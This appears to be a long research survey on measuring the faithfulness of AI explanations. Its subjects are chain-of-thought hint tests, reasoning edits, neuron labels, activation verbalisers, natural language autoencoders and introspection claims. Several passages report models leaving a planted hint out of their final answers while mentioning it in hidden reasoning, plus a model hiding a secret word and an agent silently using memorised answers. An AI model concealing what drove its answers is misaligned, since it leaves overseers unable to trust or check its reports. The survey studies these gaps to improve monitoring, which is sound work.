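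The choice of grader also changed the ranking of models. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 when graded by keywords plus panel (98.9%) but seventh when graded by Sonnet (68.3%), while OLMo-3.1-32B rose from ninth to third. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.67, with a confidence interval from 0.16 to 0.90, so 12 models are too few to tell whether the rankings usually agree. Young recommends running at least two graders and reporting the range. Grading all 10,276 cases with Sonnet cost $48.99, so most research groups could afford a second grader.

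### Why 39% and 74.8% are hard to compare

DeepSeek-R1 now has several published acknowledgement rates. Chen and colleagues reported 39%, Chua and Evans reported 59% for the professor cue, and Young's graders gave 74.8%, 91.6% and 94.8%. It would be a mistake to read these as a model becoming more honest. Young gives three reasons why his 74.8%, which comes from Sonnet, isn't directly comparable with the 39%:

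- His hints are more explicit. Chen and colleagues hid the expected answer in a snippet of Python code, while he stated in plain English that the marking program expected it.
- The company that served DeepSeek-R1 to him may have updated the model since the earlier study.
- His instructions to Sonnet defined acknowledgement more broadly.

Changing the grader moved the rate by 20 points on identical answers, from 74.8% to 94.8%. Separating the causes of the 36-point gap between the two studies would require rerunning one study with the other's hints and grader.

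The result also depends on which text the grader reads. Many reasoning models write a long "thinking" text and then a short answer for the user. In a keyword search across Young's 12 models, about 87.5% of the thinking texts mentioned the hint, compared with about 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the rates were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young suggests that models systematically suppress acknowledgement of the hint. A simpler explanation for part of the gap is that final answers are summaries and leave out most of the thinking. Either way, a user who sees only the answer is much less likely to learn about the hint than an evaluator who reads both texts.

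### Editing the reasoning

The hint test covers only influences that the evaluator has planted. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) instead tested whether the written steps affect the answer at all. They gave a 175-billion-parameter language model eight multiple-choice tasks and collected 100 samples of its reasoning for each question. The samples averaged four sentences. They then edited the samples and had the model answer again.

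In one question, 30% of a population own a television, 24% of those own at least four, and the model has to find what share of the population owns at least four. The model originally multiplied the two percentages and got 7.2%. Lanham and colleagues had another model change the 24% to 20% in the written reasoning, then let the first model continue. It calculated 6%, which wasn't an option, and chose 4.67% as the closest. The edit changed the answer, so the model was using the written reasoning.

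Shen and colleagues group such tests with others that remove a step from the reasoning. Each edit supports a different conclusion:

| Edit | If the answer changes | If the answer stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Early answering: cut off the reasoning and ask for the answer | The model still needed the missing steps | It had settled on the answer, or could finish without writing |
| Inserted mistake: corrupt one step and let the model continue | The model was using the text | It ignored the mistake, or noticed and corrected it |
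| Removed step: delete one step and keep the rest | That step mattered | It was unnecessary, or another step carried the same information |
| Paraphrase: reword the steps | The exact wording may have carried information | The ordinary meaning was enough |
| Filler: replace the reasoning with dots | The content mattered | The model didn't need the content |

Lanham and colleagues summarised the results for early answering and inserted mistakes as an area over the curve, which is 0 if the edits never change the answer and grows as they change it more often. On AQuA, a set of algebra problems, early answering scored 0.44 and inserted mistakes scored 0.52. On the easier half of ARC, a set of school science questions, the scores were 0.02 and 0.07. Written reasoning raised the model's accuracy on AQuA from 28% to 43%, but the model hardly needed it on the easy science questions, where accuracy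 was 96% either way.

Replacing the reasoning with dots did not improve accuracy over answering directly, which is evidence against the idea that the text helps only by giving the model more computing time. Paraphrasing the reasoning left accuracy almost unchanged, so its exact wording probably didn't carry useful hidden information. Both results come from a 2023 model whose reasoning was a few sentences long, and they may not hold for models that write thousands of tokens.

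An unchanged answer doesn't prove that the reasoning is unfaithful, because the model may have gone through the same steps internally and then written them down accurately. Lanham and colleagues accept this, and say only that reasoning has more ways to be unfaithful if the model settled on its answer beforehand. On seven of the eight tasks, reasoning changed the answers of a 13-billion-parameter model more often than those of the 175-billion-parameter one. This may mean that the larger model's reasoning was less faithful, or only that the larger model could work out more of the answer without writing. A benchmark based on these edits would therefore tend to give capable models lower scores on easy questions.

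A changed answer doesn't prove faithfulness either. If someone cut the sentence linking the Hohokam to the temple mounds, the model might return to "Mississippian". That would show that the sentence affected the answer, but a reader still wouldn't learn about the professor from it.

### Hints that act through the written steps

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that researchers have concluded too much from the hint test. Any explanation has to leave things out, so they think written reasoning that omits the hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful, and may still contain steps that led to the answer.

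They first ran the hint test on three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. In every combination of model, task and hint, at least 80% of the switched cases failed. They then applied two other tests to the failures. In the first, replacing the reasoning with dots changed the answer in more than 20% of the failures in many settings, and in up to 60%. The second test trains the model to unlearn one reasoning step at a time and checks whether the answer it gives without written reasoning changes. This test is lenient, since a text passes if unlearning any one of its steps changes the answer. For the smallest Llama model, at least half of the texts that could be tested this way passed.

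Their most direct evidence separates two routes by which a hint can affect the answer. Write p(question, reasoning) for the probability that the model gives the hinted answer. Then:

direct effect = p(hinted question, old reasoning) − p(plain question, old reasoning)

indirect effect = p(plain question, new reasoning) − p(plain question, old reasoning)

The old reasoning is what the model wrote without the hint, and the new reasoning is what it wrote with the hint. Suppose the hinted answer has a probability of 0.10 with the plain question and the old reasoning. Adding only the hint raises it to 0.30, so the direct effect is 0.20. Swapping in only the new reasoning raises it to 0.35, so the indirect effect is 0.25. With the professor hint, the indirect effect was clearly above zero for all three models on all three tasks, even though the new reasoning didn't acknowledge the hint. So the written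 steps influenced the answer and weren't only added after the model had settled on it.

But a text can affect an answer without reporting what caused that answer. If someone inserts the false sentence about the Hohokam into a prompt that never mentions the professor, the model may well answer "Hohokam" because the sentence suggests that answer. The indirect effect would be large, but a reader would still not know why the model wrote the sentence. Some reasoning also states its final answer. Lanham and colleagues avoided paraphrasing whole texts because the stated answer would trivially lead the model to repeat it. An indirect effect may partly reflect the same kind of copying.

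Zaman and Srivastava also sampled many responses to each question and estimated the probability that at least one acknowledged the hint. For Gemma 3 4B with the professor hint, this probability reached nearly 90% with 16 samples. They infer from this that the model can report the hint but often leaves it out. However, 16 independent samples would reach 89% if each had only a 13% chance of acknowledging the hint, and a user normally sees just one response. With hints hidden in metadata or marked by black squares, extra samples made little difference for these three models. They argue that random variation would have raised the probability there too, but a 0.5% chance per sample would produce only an 8% probability after 16 samples.

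Their grader was also weak. It agreed with their own labels 80% of the time, but only 36% of the acknowledgements it reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones. Agreement can still be high when acknowledgements are rare. They repeated the first two tests on texts that contained none of the hint's words, and their findings held.

The disagreement is partly about what the explanation means. Zaman and Srivastava describe the hint test as measuring whether a model reports a known influence, and it works for that purpose. Anyone who wants to know whether a reader of the reasoning could miss an undisclosed influence needs this test, and for them an omission is a failure however the hint affected the answer. The test is less suitable for deciding whether the steps the model wrote down were part of the computation. Zaman and Srivastava recommend reporting edits and indirect effects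 alongside it. Researchers have also begun to test the metrics themselves, and Sun's thesis includes a framework for this.

### Predicting answers to altered questions

Another approach, counterfactual simulatability, tests whether an explanation helps a reader predict what the model will do when the question changes. The evaluator shows the reader a question, the model's answer and its reasoning. The reader then predicts the model's answers to altered versions of the question, and the evaluator runs the model to see which predictions were right.

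In the temple-mound example, one altered version could have the professor favour a third culture. If the reasoning included the professor's opinion as a reason for the answer, the reader would predict that the model will switch again. If it included only praise for the Hohokam's farming, the reader would predict "Hohokam" and probably be wrong. The grader compares the prediction with the model's next answer, and so doesn't have to decide whether a phrase counts as an acknowledgement.

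The reader also needs to make predictions without seeing the reasoning, since many answers are easy to guess. Suppose a reader predicts 70 of 100 altered answers correctly without the reasoning and 82 with it. The reasoning contributed 12 of a possible 30 points, or 40%, so the raw score of 82% overstates how much it helped.

The score depends heavily on which alterations the evaluator chooses. If the evaluator changed only the crops and left the professor alone, reasoning that never mentions the professor could score well. Zaman and Srivastava make a similar point about simulatability in general: a text can let a reader reproduce the model's prediction without mentioning the hint. The score also depends on the reader, because an expert or a strong language model may infer things that the reasoning doesn't state. Even an explanation that allows perfect predictions need not describe the computation,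 as with the highlighted punctuation marks that Jacovi and Goldberg imagined.

### When models stop following hints

Developers publish system cards that describe a new model's capabilities and risks. In cards for recent Claude models, Anthropic says that its best earlier tests of reasoning faithfulness, including the one by Chen and colleagues, no longer give meaningful results because they depend on subtle misbehaviour that these models rarely show. Anthropic doesn't call this saturation. It says it has no reliable metric and is working on alternatives.

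The acknowledgement rate counts only cases where the model switched to the hinted answer, so a model that ignores hints leaves very few cases to grade. This problem is different from scores crowding together near the ceiling. Suppose a model switches to a wrong hinted answer on 20 of 1,000 questions and acknowledges the hint in ten of those cases. The rate is 50%, with a margin of error of about 22 points. If the model would have switched to the hinted answer by chance on 1% of questions, the hint caused only half of the 20 switches, and the model may have acknowledged it in every one of those.

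The test may still be usable with hints that point to the right answer. More recent informal tests found that Claude models do follow hints, though less often when the hint is wrong, and that they acknowledge wrong hints more often than right ones. Young cites a similar result by Cornish and Rogers, who gave 445 logic puzzles to DeepSeek-R1. The model acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. Evaluators have mostly preferred wrong hints because a switch from a right answer to a wrong one is easier to attribute to the hint. If these results hold more widely, using wrong hints gives evaluators fewer cases to grade and overstates how often models acknowledge hints.

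## Testing written descriptions of activations and components

Unlike written reasoning, which comes from the model itself, descriptions of neurons and activations usually come from a second language model. The second model also uses its own knowledge, so a description can be correct without being based on information from the network it describes.

### Scoring a label by the activity it predicts

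Most scoring of neuron labels follows a procedure that Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) introduced at OpenAI in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*:

1. GPT-4 reads five text excerpts, each 64 tokens long, on which a neuron was especially active. It then writes a label, such as "references to pets".
2. GPT-4 sees only the label and some new text, and predicts how active the neuron will be on each token.
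3. The score is the correlation between the predicted and the real activity. A perfect label gets 1, and one with no bearing on the neuron should get about 0.

According to *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026), only about 1,000 of the labels for GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons scored 0.8 or more, and scores fell further for larger models.

### Why a vague label can score well

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) gives the example of a neuron that is active on pictures of pets. The test set has six pictures, two of dogs and one each of a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. If evaluators check only whether the label fits the pictures that activate the neuron, "pet" gets a perfect score, but so does "animal". If they check only whether the neuron is active on the pictures that fit the label, "animal" drops to 50%, but "dog" gets a perfect score even though it misses the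 cat. Only "pet" gets a perfect score on both checks, so the evaluators need both to single it out.

Bills and colleagues drew half of each test sample from the neuron's most active excerpts and half at random. This still favours overly broad labels when concepts are rare. Suppose 1% of passages mention pets, another 1% mention other animals, and the neuron is active only on the pet passages. Over all passages, the label "pet" has a correlation of 1 with the neuron's activity, and "animal" has a correlation of 0.70. In a sample of 25 top passages and 25 random ones, there is a 78% chance that no random passage mentions an animal other than a pet. In that case, the two labels make the same predictions and both score 1.

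To test for this bias, Oikarinen and colleagues took correct labels, doubled the number of inputs marked as examples of the concept by adding random ones, and checked whether each metric's score fell. Ordinary correlation fell for 99.9% of neurons, but correlation on top-and-random samples fell for only 60.3%. They also measured how reliably each metric scored correct labels above wrong ones on neurons with a known function. Ordinary correlation reached 0.88 and the top-and-random version 0.66, where 1 is perfect.

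An independent audit of the GPT-4 labels fits this account. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues treated each label as a claim that the neuron is active on all inputs that mention the concept and on no others, and found that even the most confident labels had high error rates.

They also tested whether the neurons affect the model's output as their labels suggest. If a neuron represents years, replacing its value with its value on an input about a different year should change the output accordingly. These replacements had little or no such effect. This is evidence against reading a label as a description of the neuron's role in the computation. Bills and colleagues had described their labels as correlational and had not claimed that they captured this role. A label may still correctly describe when the neuron is active.

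### The same feature on another sample

Researchers now often label the features of a sparse autoencoder instead of neurons. A sparse autoencoder is an extra network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary, ideally with a single meaning per feature. The scoring procedure has changed less. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) compared the original simulation score with three newer ones. In the detection score, for example, a language model uses the label to tell a feature's most active passages from random ones, and the score is the AUROC on this task.

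One study varied the source of the text, the random draw of examples, the model that wrote the label and the wording of the label. For simulation scores on a small model, Pythia-160M, the random draw accounted for 59% of the variance, while the design of the autoencoder accounted for less than 7%. When a paper compares two designs on a single draw, the difference it reports may therefore be due to chance.

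Much of this instability does not appear in the averages. Across four text sources, the mean simulation score for Pythia-160M stayed between 0.57 and 0.71, but the ten highest-scoring features on one draw did not reliably overlap with the ten highest on another. With about 250 features, two lists of ten picked at random would share 0.4 features on average. Rewording a label changed the simulation and detection rankings far less than changing the draw did.

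Scores may differ between text sources for a valid reason, such as a feature being specific to computer code. Larger samples might also give steadier results, since each source supplied only 10,000 sequences of 32 tokens. A stable score can still be invalid. Detection was the most stable of the four scores, but it combines AUROC with a comparison of top and random passages, and Oikarinen and colleagues found that AUROC often fails to detect overly general labels.

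### Verbalisers and the no-access baseline

A neuron label summarises many inputs, while a verbaliser describes the activations from a single input. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) examined two verbalisation methods. Patchscopes copies an activation from the target model into a verbaliser while the verbaliser processes a prompt such as "The name of the city is". It needs no training if the two models are the same. Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) trains the verbaliser to answer questions about activations. Li and colleagues call information "privileged" if it is available from the target's internal states but not from its input or by prompting the target.

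Earlier papers often tested verbalisers on feature extraction, in which the target model reads a text that mentions, say, the United States, and the verbaliser has to name the country's currency from the activations. Li and colleagues gave the same question to the same kind of model with the input text and no activations. As another control, they trained a model to reconstruct the input text from the target's activations, then had an ordinary model answer from the reconstruction. The table shows the share of correct answers with Llama 3.1 8B as both target and verbaliser.

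| What to name | Patchscopes | LIT | Input text only | Reconstructed text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A country's currency | 0.31 | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| A food's country | 0.21 | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| An athlete's position | 0.41 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| An athlete's sport | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| A product's company | 0.32 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| A star's constellation | 0.28 | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.42 |
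| Average | 0.38 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

A text-only baseline with no access to the target matched LIT's average of 0.64, so that score does not by itself show that LIT can read the target's knowledge. With another model, Ministral, the baseline scored higher than LIT, at 0.68 against 0.61. The reconstruction result shows how a verbaliser could succeed without learning anything about the target's computation, by recovering the text from the activations and answering from its own knowledge.

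LIT beat the text-only baseline on both athlete questions, and the differences were statistically significant for Llama. The gap could reflect some privileged information, or it could come from the marking, which accepted an answer only if it appeared within the first 20 tokens. LIT's training favours short answers, while an ordinary chat model may use up the 20 tokens on an introduction.

### Whose knowledge the description contains

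To separate the target model's knowledge from the verbaliser's, Li and colleagues invented people with a home country, a favourite food and four other attributes, and trained target models on their biographies. The verbalisers had never seen these biographies. In the first version of this dataset, PersonaQA, the attributes fit the names, so a person with an Italian name might like pizza. LIT named the right country 72% of the time. Li and colleagues then shuffled the attributes among the people and trained a new target, and LIT's accuracy fell to 3%. Given activations from the new target, the verbaliser's answers matched the unshuffled attributes better, although the new target had never learned them, so its answers were apparently based on the names. In a third version, with made-up names and made-up attributes, both methods scored 0.00 on all six questions.

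They then trained the verbaliser itself on an extended set of the made-up facts. LIT's average over the six questions was 0.24 with a target that had learned the facts and 0.27 with one that had not. A faithful verbaliser would have scored zero with the second target, because that target did not contain the answers. Part of the 0.27 may come from guessing, since each attribute had at most ten possible values, but correct guesses would not have come from the target either.

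The zeros in the third version are harder to interpret. A verbaliser can't recover a fact that the activations don't contain in readable form, even if the target can produce it when prompted. On the extended set, a simple classifier trained on the target's activations was right only 18% to 38% of the time, depending on the attribute, so the test itself may account for some of the failure. A benchmark like this needs an estimate of the highest achievable score as well as a no-access baseline.

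### Activation Oracles

In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) tried to build a more general verbaliser by training it on more varied tasks. They trained their oracles on about a million examples of three kinds: questions about a model's instructions, yes/no questions about a text, and predictions of the words just before or after the point where the activations came from. They tested the oracles on activations from models with extra training, which the oracles had not been trained on.

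On Karvonen and colleagues' version of the shuffled PersonaQA, the openly available models rose from about 5% without oracle training to about 14% with it, and Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. The prompt contained only a name and the shuffling removed the link between names and attributes, so text reconstruction doesn't easily explain these scores. Karvonen and colleagues were also unsure how high scores could go, because their target models answered over 80% of open-ended questions about the people correctly but were close to chance on yes/no questions about the same facts.

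In another test, a model had learned to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. This is good evidence that the oracle had access to information beyond the prompt, though most of its answers were still wrong. Karvonen and colleagues warn that the oracles often guess when they have little information, because nobody trained them to express uncertainty.

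*Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere et al., 2026) introduces AObench, a test suite built around these weaknesses. It also introduces training questions that are hard to answer by reconstructing the text. A language model split a piece of the target's written reasoning in two and wrote a question about the second part. The answer had to be hard to infer from the words of the first part but plausibly present in the activations from that part.

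AObench scores invented details and vagueness separately, because a verbaliser can avoid one by producing the other. For example, "The model is thinking about a problem" is too vague to be false, but it is seldom useful. When Bauer and colleagues trained an oracle on their more specific questions, it at first invented more details. They attribute this to the oracle making more checkable claims.

They also found a measurement problem that made earlier oracles look worse than they were. On a yes/no test for sycophancy, the original oracle answered "no" so often that its accuracy was 0.50, which is chance. But it tended to give "yes" a higher probability when "yes" was correct, and its AUROC was 0.83. For open-ended questions, they suggest sampling several times and keeping only the answers that recur. On the secret-word test, single answers were right 46.6% of the time. When at least eight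 of ten samples had to agree, the oracle answered only 19.4% of the items, but 94.3% of those answers were right. Agreement works as a filter here because the wrong answers vary. A verbaliser that guesses from a stereotype, as on PersonaQA, might repeat the same wrong answer ten times.

### Descriptions that have to rebuild the activation

Natural language autoencoders (Fraser-Taliente et al., 2026) have a built-in score. A verbaliser turns an activation h into text, a second model, the reconstructor, turns the text back into an activation ĥ, and training rewards both for making ĥ point in the same direction as h. If the reconstructor recovers h well, the text must carry a good deal of information about h.

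Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that text can identify an activation without describing it truthfully. If the verbaliser writes "a sentence about tax law" whenever the activation concerns a French city, and the reconstructor learns this code, the reconstruction can be perfect even though every such description is false. The same problem arose in L2X, whose selector encoded a digit in the position of one pixel. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) notes that the method's developers warned that nothing in the training objective forces the descriptions to be faithful.

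An experiment in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) suggests that training doesn't reliably remove false claims. When a verbaliser started with implausible descriptions, a language-model judge rated only 0.7% of its claims plausible at the end of training, compared with 7.6% for a verbaliser that started the usual way. Nobody had validated the judge, and plausibility is not the same as faithfulness, but a training objective that selected for true claims should have narrowed this gap.

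Chen (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, measured how informative the descriptions were separately from how well their claims were supported. With training, the descriptions became more useful for predicting the model's behaviour but also included more unsupported details. A single usefulness score would have shown only the improvement. Chen's alternative trains the verbaliser on the whole range of activations compatible with a description, instead of a single reconstruction. In tests on three model families, it kept the gain in usefulness and limited the growth in unsupported details.

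Other designs make it easier to see where a description comes from. In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) recover the source text from an activation, then have a separate model answer questions from that text. Their method recovered up to 17.1 percentage points more of the gist and 9.3 more of the details than the strongest earlier method. Readers can inspect the intermediate text, but by Li and colleagues' standard, the recovered input does not yet count as privileged information. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) uses a control that would suit many verbalisers. It keeps the candidate descriptions fixed, swaps in an activation from an input with different content, and checks whether their ranking changes. If the ranking stays the same, it probably reflects the verbaliser's biases.

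### Whether models can report on their own states

Having a model describe its own states would avoid the problem of a second model's knowledge. Karvonen and colleagues cite another team's finding that models explain their own computations better than a different model does. Other researchers go further and claim that models can introspect.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, dispute the evidence, partly by using the same kind of baseline without access to the model's internal states. In one earlier experiment, researchers measured whether a model's activations favoured its own knowledge or a contradictory statement in the prompt, sorted the results into three classes, and asked the model to predict the class. Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers to do this using only the initial numerical representations of two names from each example, such as "France"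 and "Rome". For Llama 3 70B, the classifiers scored 0.50 and 0.55 on the two versions of the task, while the model scored 0.46 and 0.54. The classifiers may have had an easier task because they had up to 450 training examples, compared with 30 in the model's prompt. The result still shows that success on this task doesn't require access to internal states.

In another experiment, the model could predict labels based on a direction in its activations that tracked ethical violations. When Singh and colleagues derived the direction from randomly shuffled labels instead, the model did little better than if it had always chosen the more common label. They take this as evidence that the model originally succeeded by using the meaning of the sentences. But an arbitrary direction might be hard to learn from a few examples even for a model that can access its own activations.

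The third case does guarantee privileged access, because the experimenters add a concept directly to the activations and ask the model whether it notices. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 3 32B often detected the injection and gave few false alarms. But they also reported an injected thought when the prompt told them to be obsessed with a concept. Both models still failed to tell the injection from the prompt when they were given "the prompt was manipulated" as a third option. They may be detecting that something is odd but not where it came from.

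Singh and colleagues argue that introspection in the strong sense also requires the model to represent its own representations. A faithfulness benchmark needs only the first condition, because a report that anyone could write from the prompt contains nothing specific about the computation. The second is unnecessary because a report can be accurate however the model produces it.

### Agents that explain circuits

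Researchers have also begun to automate the explanation of whole circuits, which requires working out what each component does and which components do the same job. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, built a research agent on Claude Opus 4.1 and compared its explanations with six published analyses. Two covered the IOI task, one in GPT-2 small and one in Pythia-160M. The other four covered Greater-Than, acronyms, the colours of objects, and which object is in which box.

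The agent received a list of the circuit's components and 20 example prompts. For each component, it proposed three to five hypotheses, chose experiments, and revised its hypotheses based on the results. It could look at attention weights, convert intermediate activations into word probabilities, and replace a component's signal with the one from another prompt. On average, it went through 4.5 rounds and used its tools 14.2 times per component. Claude then sorted the components into groups with a shared function. In a simpler system, Claude received a fixed set of experimental results and wrote its explanation in a single pass. GPT-5 judged both systems by matching each explanation to a published one.

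Both systems came fairly close to the published analyses, and the agent did no better overall than the one-shot system. The score covers only the final explanation, so the agent gets no credit for checks such as replacing the people in a prompt with a company and its client. An explanation that improves on the published one also counts as an error, as in tests of circuit-finding methods. The agent's result therefore may not mean that choosing experiments is of little use.

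The published analysis of Pythia-160M calls one head a "previous-token" head, meaning that it attends to the token just before the current one. The agent didn't find this pattern consistently. When Haklay and colleagues checked 150 examples from a general text collection, the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of them. The head could behave more regularly on IOI sentences, so the label may be too broad rather than wrong. Either way, it is a poor reference answer for judging other explanations.

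### Remembering the answer

Claude's training data also included at least one of the answers. When Haklay and colleagues asked it about the IOI circuit without giving it any experimental results, it listed the heads by layer and number and described their functions. GPT-5, the judge, also showed signs of having memorised these details. For the task with objects in boxes, Claude didn't identify the paper but guessed an algorithm much like the published one.

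The memorisation was easy to miss because Claude never said that it recognised the task while analysing the circuit, and most of its explanations didn't use the original paper's vocabulary. Its explanations were also imperfect, so an imperfect score doesn't prove that a model hasn't memorised the answers.

To find out how much the systems relied on memory, Haklay and colleagues mixed the IOI results with a randomly rearranged copy of themselves:

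evidence shown = (1 − α) × real result + α × rearranged result

The evidence is intact at α = 0 and entirely noise at α = 1. Accuracy hardly changed at lower noise levels and fell substantially only when α exceeded 0.7. This fall shows that both systems used the evidence, since noise would not have affected answers drawn from memory alone. The stable accuracy at lower noise levels is ambiguous, as Haklay and colleagues acknowledge. Claude may have filled the gaps from memory, or it may have identified the pattern despite the noise. Suppose the right name has a probability of 0.9 on each of ten prompts. At α = 0.7, it still has a probability of at least 0.27 on every prompt, while the word made most likely by the noise changes from prompt to prompt if the rearrangements differ. A careful reader could work out the pattern without having read the paper.

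### Swapping the weights of similar components

Haklay and colleagues propose a test that needs no published analysis. If two attention heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should leave the model's output almost unchanged. They exchange separately the weights that decide where a head looks and those that decide what it copies. After each swap, they measure how far the model's next-word probabilities have moved, using the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical probabilities. The distance between two heads is the average of the two results:

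distance = ½ (shift from swapping where they look + shift from swapping what they copy)

They compute this over 40 examples for every pair of heads, then check whether heads in the same group are close together. A head's silhouette score is (b − a)/max(a, b), where a is its average distance to the other heads in its group and b is its average distance to the nearest other group. With a = 0.1 and b = 0.4, the score is 0.75. A negative score means the head is closer to another group than to its own.

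The table gives the average silhouette scores. The last column is Kendall's rank correlation between a grouping's silhouette score and its agreement with the published groups, where 1 means both measures rank the groupings in the same order and 0 means no relation.

| Task | Random groups | Published groups | Agent | One-shot | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 | 0.74 |
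| IOI, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 | 0.51 |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.32 |
| Objects in boxes | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 | 0.38 |

The published groups beat random ones on all five tasks, so the distances measure something real. But their scores are still low, at 0.21 or less. Either the heads within the published groups are only loosely similar in function, or swapping weights is a noisy measure of shared function. For example, heads in different layers receive different signals, so a swap may cause damage even when both heads have the same function. The rank correlations can't show which explanation is right, because they use as their standard the published groups, which the paper had questioned.

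The test covers only attention heads, and Haklay and colleagues present it as a proof of concept. Its largest limitation for judging written descriptions is that they don't affect the score. If an agent grouped the name-mover heads correctly but described them as previous-token heads, the silhouette score would be the same. The test can help a researcher choose the most coherent of several groupings, but checking the descriptions requires a separate experiment, such as using them to predict what each head will do on new prompts.

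## Measuring what an uninformative explanation scores

The published groups of attention heads scored at most 0.21 in the weight-swapping test, while random groups scored between −0.18 and −0.28. Without that comparison, the published groups' scores would look like failure. Every faithfulness score needs a baseline from uninformative explanations, but an explanation can be uninformative in several ways, and each gives a different baseline. If the rating always comes last in the film reviews, an evaluator who tries random highlights but not the rule "highlight the last item" will set the baseline 90 points too low.

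### Four controls

| Control | What the evaluator does | What a clear lead over it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Random explanation of the same size | Picks as many words, connections or directions as the real explanation has, at random | The score comes from the explanation's size or from damage done by the test |
| Random weights | Runs the same method on a network with the same architecture and random weights | The score comes from the architecture, the input or the method |
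| Shuffled labels | Trains on data whose labels are in random order | The score comes from patterns in the inputs that have nothing to do with the labels |
| Simple method that ignores the model | Applies a fixed rule to the input | Anyone could have produced the explanation without the model |

The random highlights in *ERASER* and *ICE* are controls of the first kind, and the text-only baselines for verbalisers belong to the last.

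Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, compared sparse autoencoders with random explanations of the same size. Each feature in an autoencoder's dictionary has a direction, the list of numbers it adds when the autoencoder rebuilds an activation. The researchers fixed these directions at random values and trained only the part that decides when each feature is active. They then looked for the single feature that best predicted a concept such as positive sentiment. At one setting, the autoencoder with random directions and a fully trained one both scored 0.70, where guessing scores 0.50. With tens of thousands of features to choose from, some will match almost any concept by chance.

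The headline comparison by Korznikov and colleagues used a weaker control than fully random directions. When a language model had to predict from a feature's label which passages activated it, the trained autoencoder scored 0.90 and the control 0.88. But the control's directions could move during training, as long as their cosine similarity to the random starting point stayed at 0.8 or more. A direction at that limit can have 36% of its squared length in a learned component, so the control isn't uninformative. Fully random directions did worse than the trained autoencoder on some tests. On one that edits features so that the model places Paris in Japan but still has Parisians speaking French, they scored 0.57 to 0.62, compared with about 0.72 to 0.74 for the trained autoencoder. The results are good evidence against relying on the concept-prediction score, but they don't show that random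 features are as good as learned ones. Korznikov and colleagues describe their work as a critique of the metrics, not a verdict on sparse autoencoders.

### Saliency maps and edge detectors

Researchers often judged saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that supposedly mattered to an image classifier, by how convincing they looked. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a classifier's weights with random ones, working back from the output towards the input, and compared each new map with the original. Maps from plain gradients changed, as they should, but maps from Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative values while passing gradients back through the network, did not change even when all the weights were random.

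Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. A bird's outline remained visible after Adebayo and colleagues randomised the weights in many layers, because the method multiplies a gradient by the pixel's own value. In a picture of a white digit on a black background, the background pixels are 0, so their products are 0 whatever the gradient is, and the digit shows up in the map even if the network is untrained. The signs of the importance scores did depend on the weights. When the researchers kept the signs, the correlation with the original map fell to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers, but the maps still looked similar when they ignored the signs.

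They also trained networks on images of digits with shuffled labels. The networks memorised over 95% of the training labels but did no better than chance on new images. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of each digit. If a map of a medical scan stays the same when the network is retrained on randomly assigned diagnoses, the map can't explain how the scan relates to the diagnosis.

"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" compared saliency maps with the output of an edge detector, a standard image-processing tool that marks sharp changes in brightness and ignores the model. Some of the maps looked strikingly similar to that output. The paper traces part of the resemblance to the network's architecture. In a network with one layer of random filters, the gradient at a pixel depends on which nearby filter positions are active. The pattern of active positions is the same throughout a uniform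 area and changes at an edge, so edges show up in the gradient without any training.

Later researchers questioned what a failure on these tests means. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) objects that the original tests used unsigned attribution maps, and cites work in which methods failed because of the choice of task rather than insensitivity to the weights. Results also depend on the model. In *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026), randomising layers degraded the explanations more for a pretrained network than for one trained from scratch.

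Passing is also weak evidence. A method that used the weights only to seed a random number generator would pass because it would give a different map for every network, but its maps would be noise.

### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied the random-weights control to sparse autoencoders. They used Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and trained separate autoencoders on several versions of each:

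- the trained model
- a version with every weight redrawn at random, keeping the mean and variance of each weight matrix
- a version with random weights but the original embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token at the input
- the model as it was before training began
- the trained model with fresh noise in place of the embedding each time a token appeared

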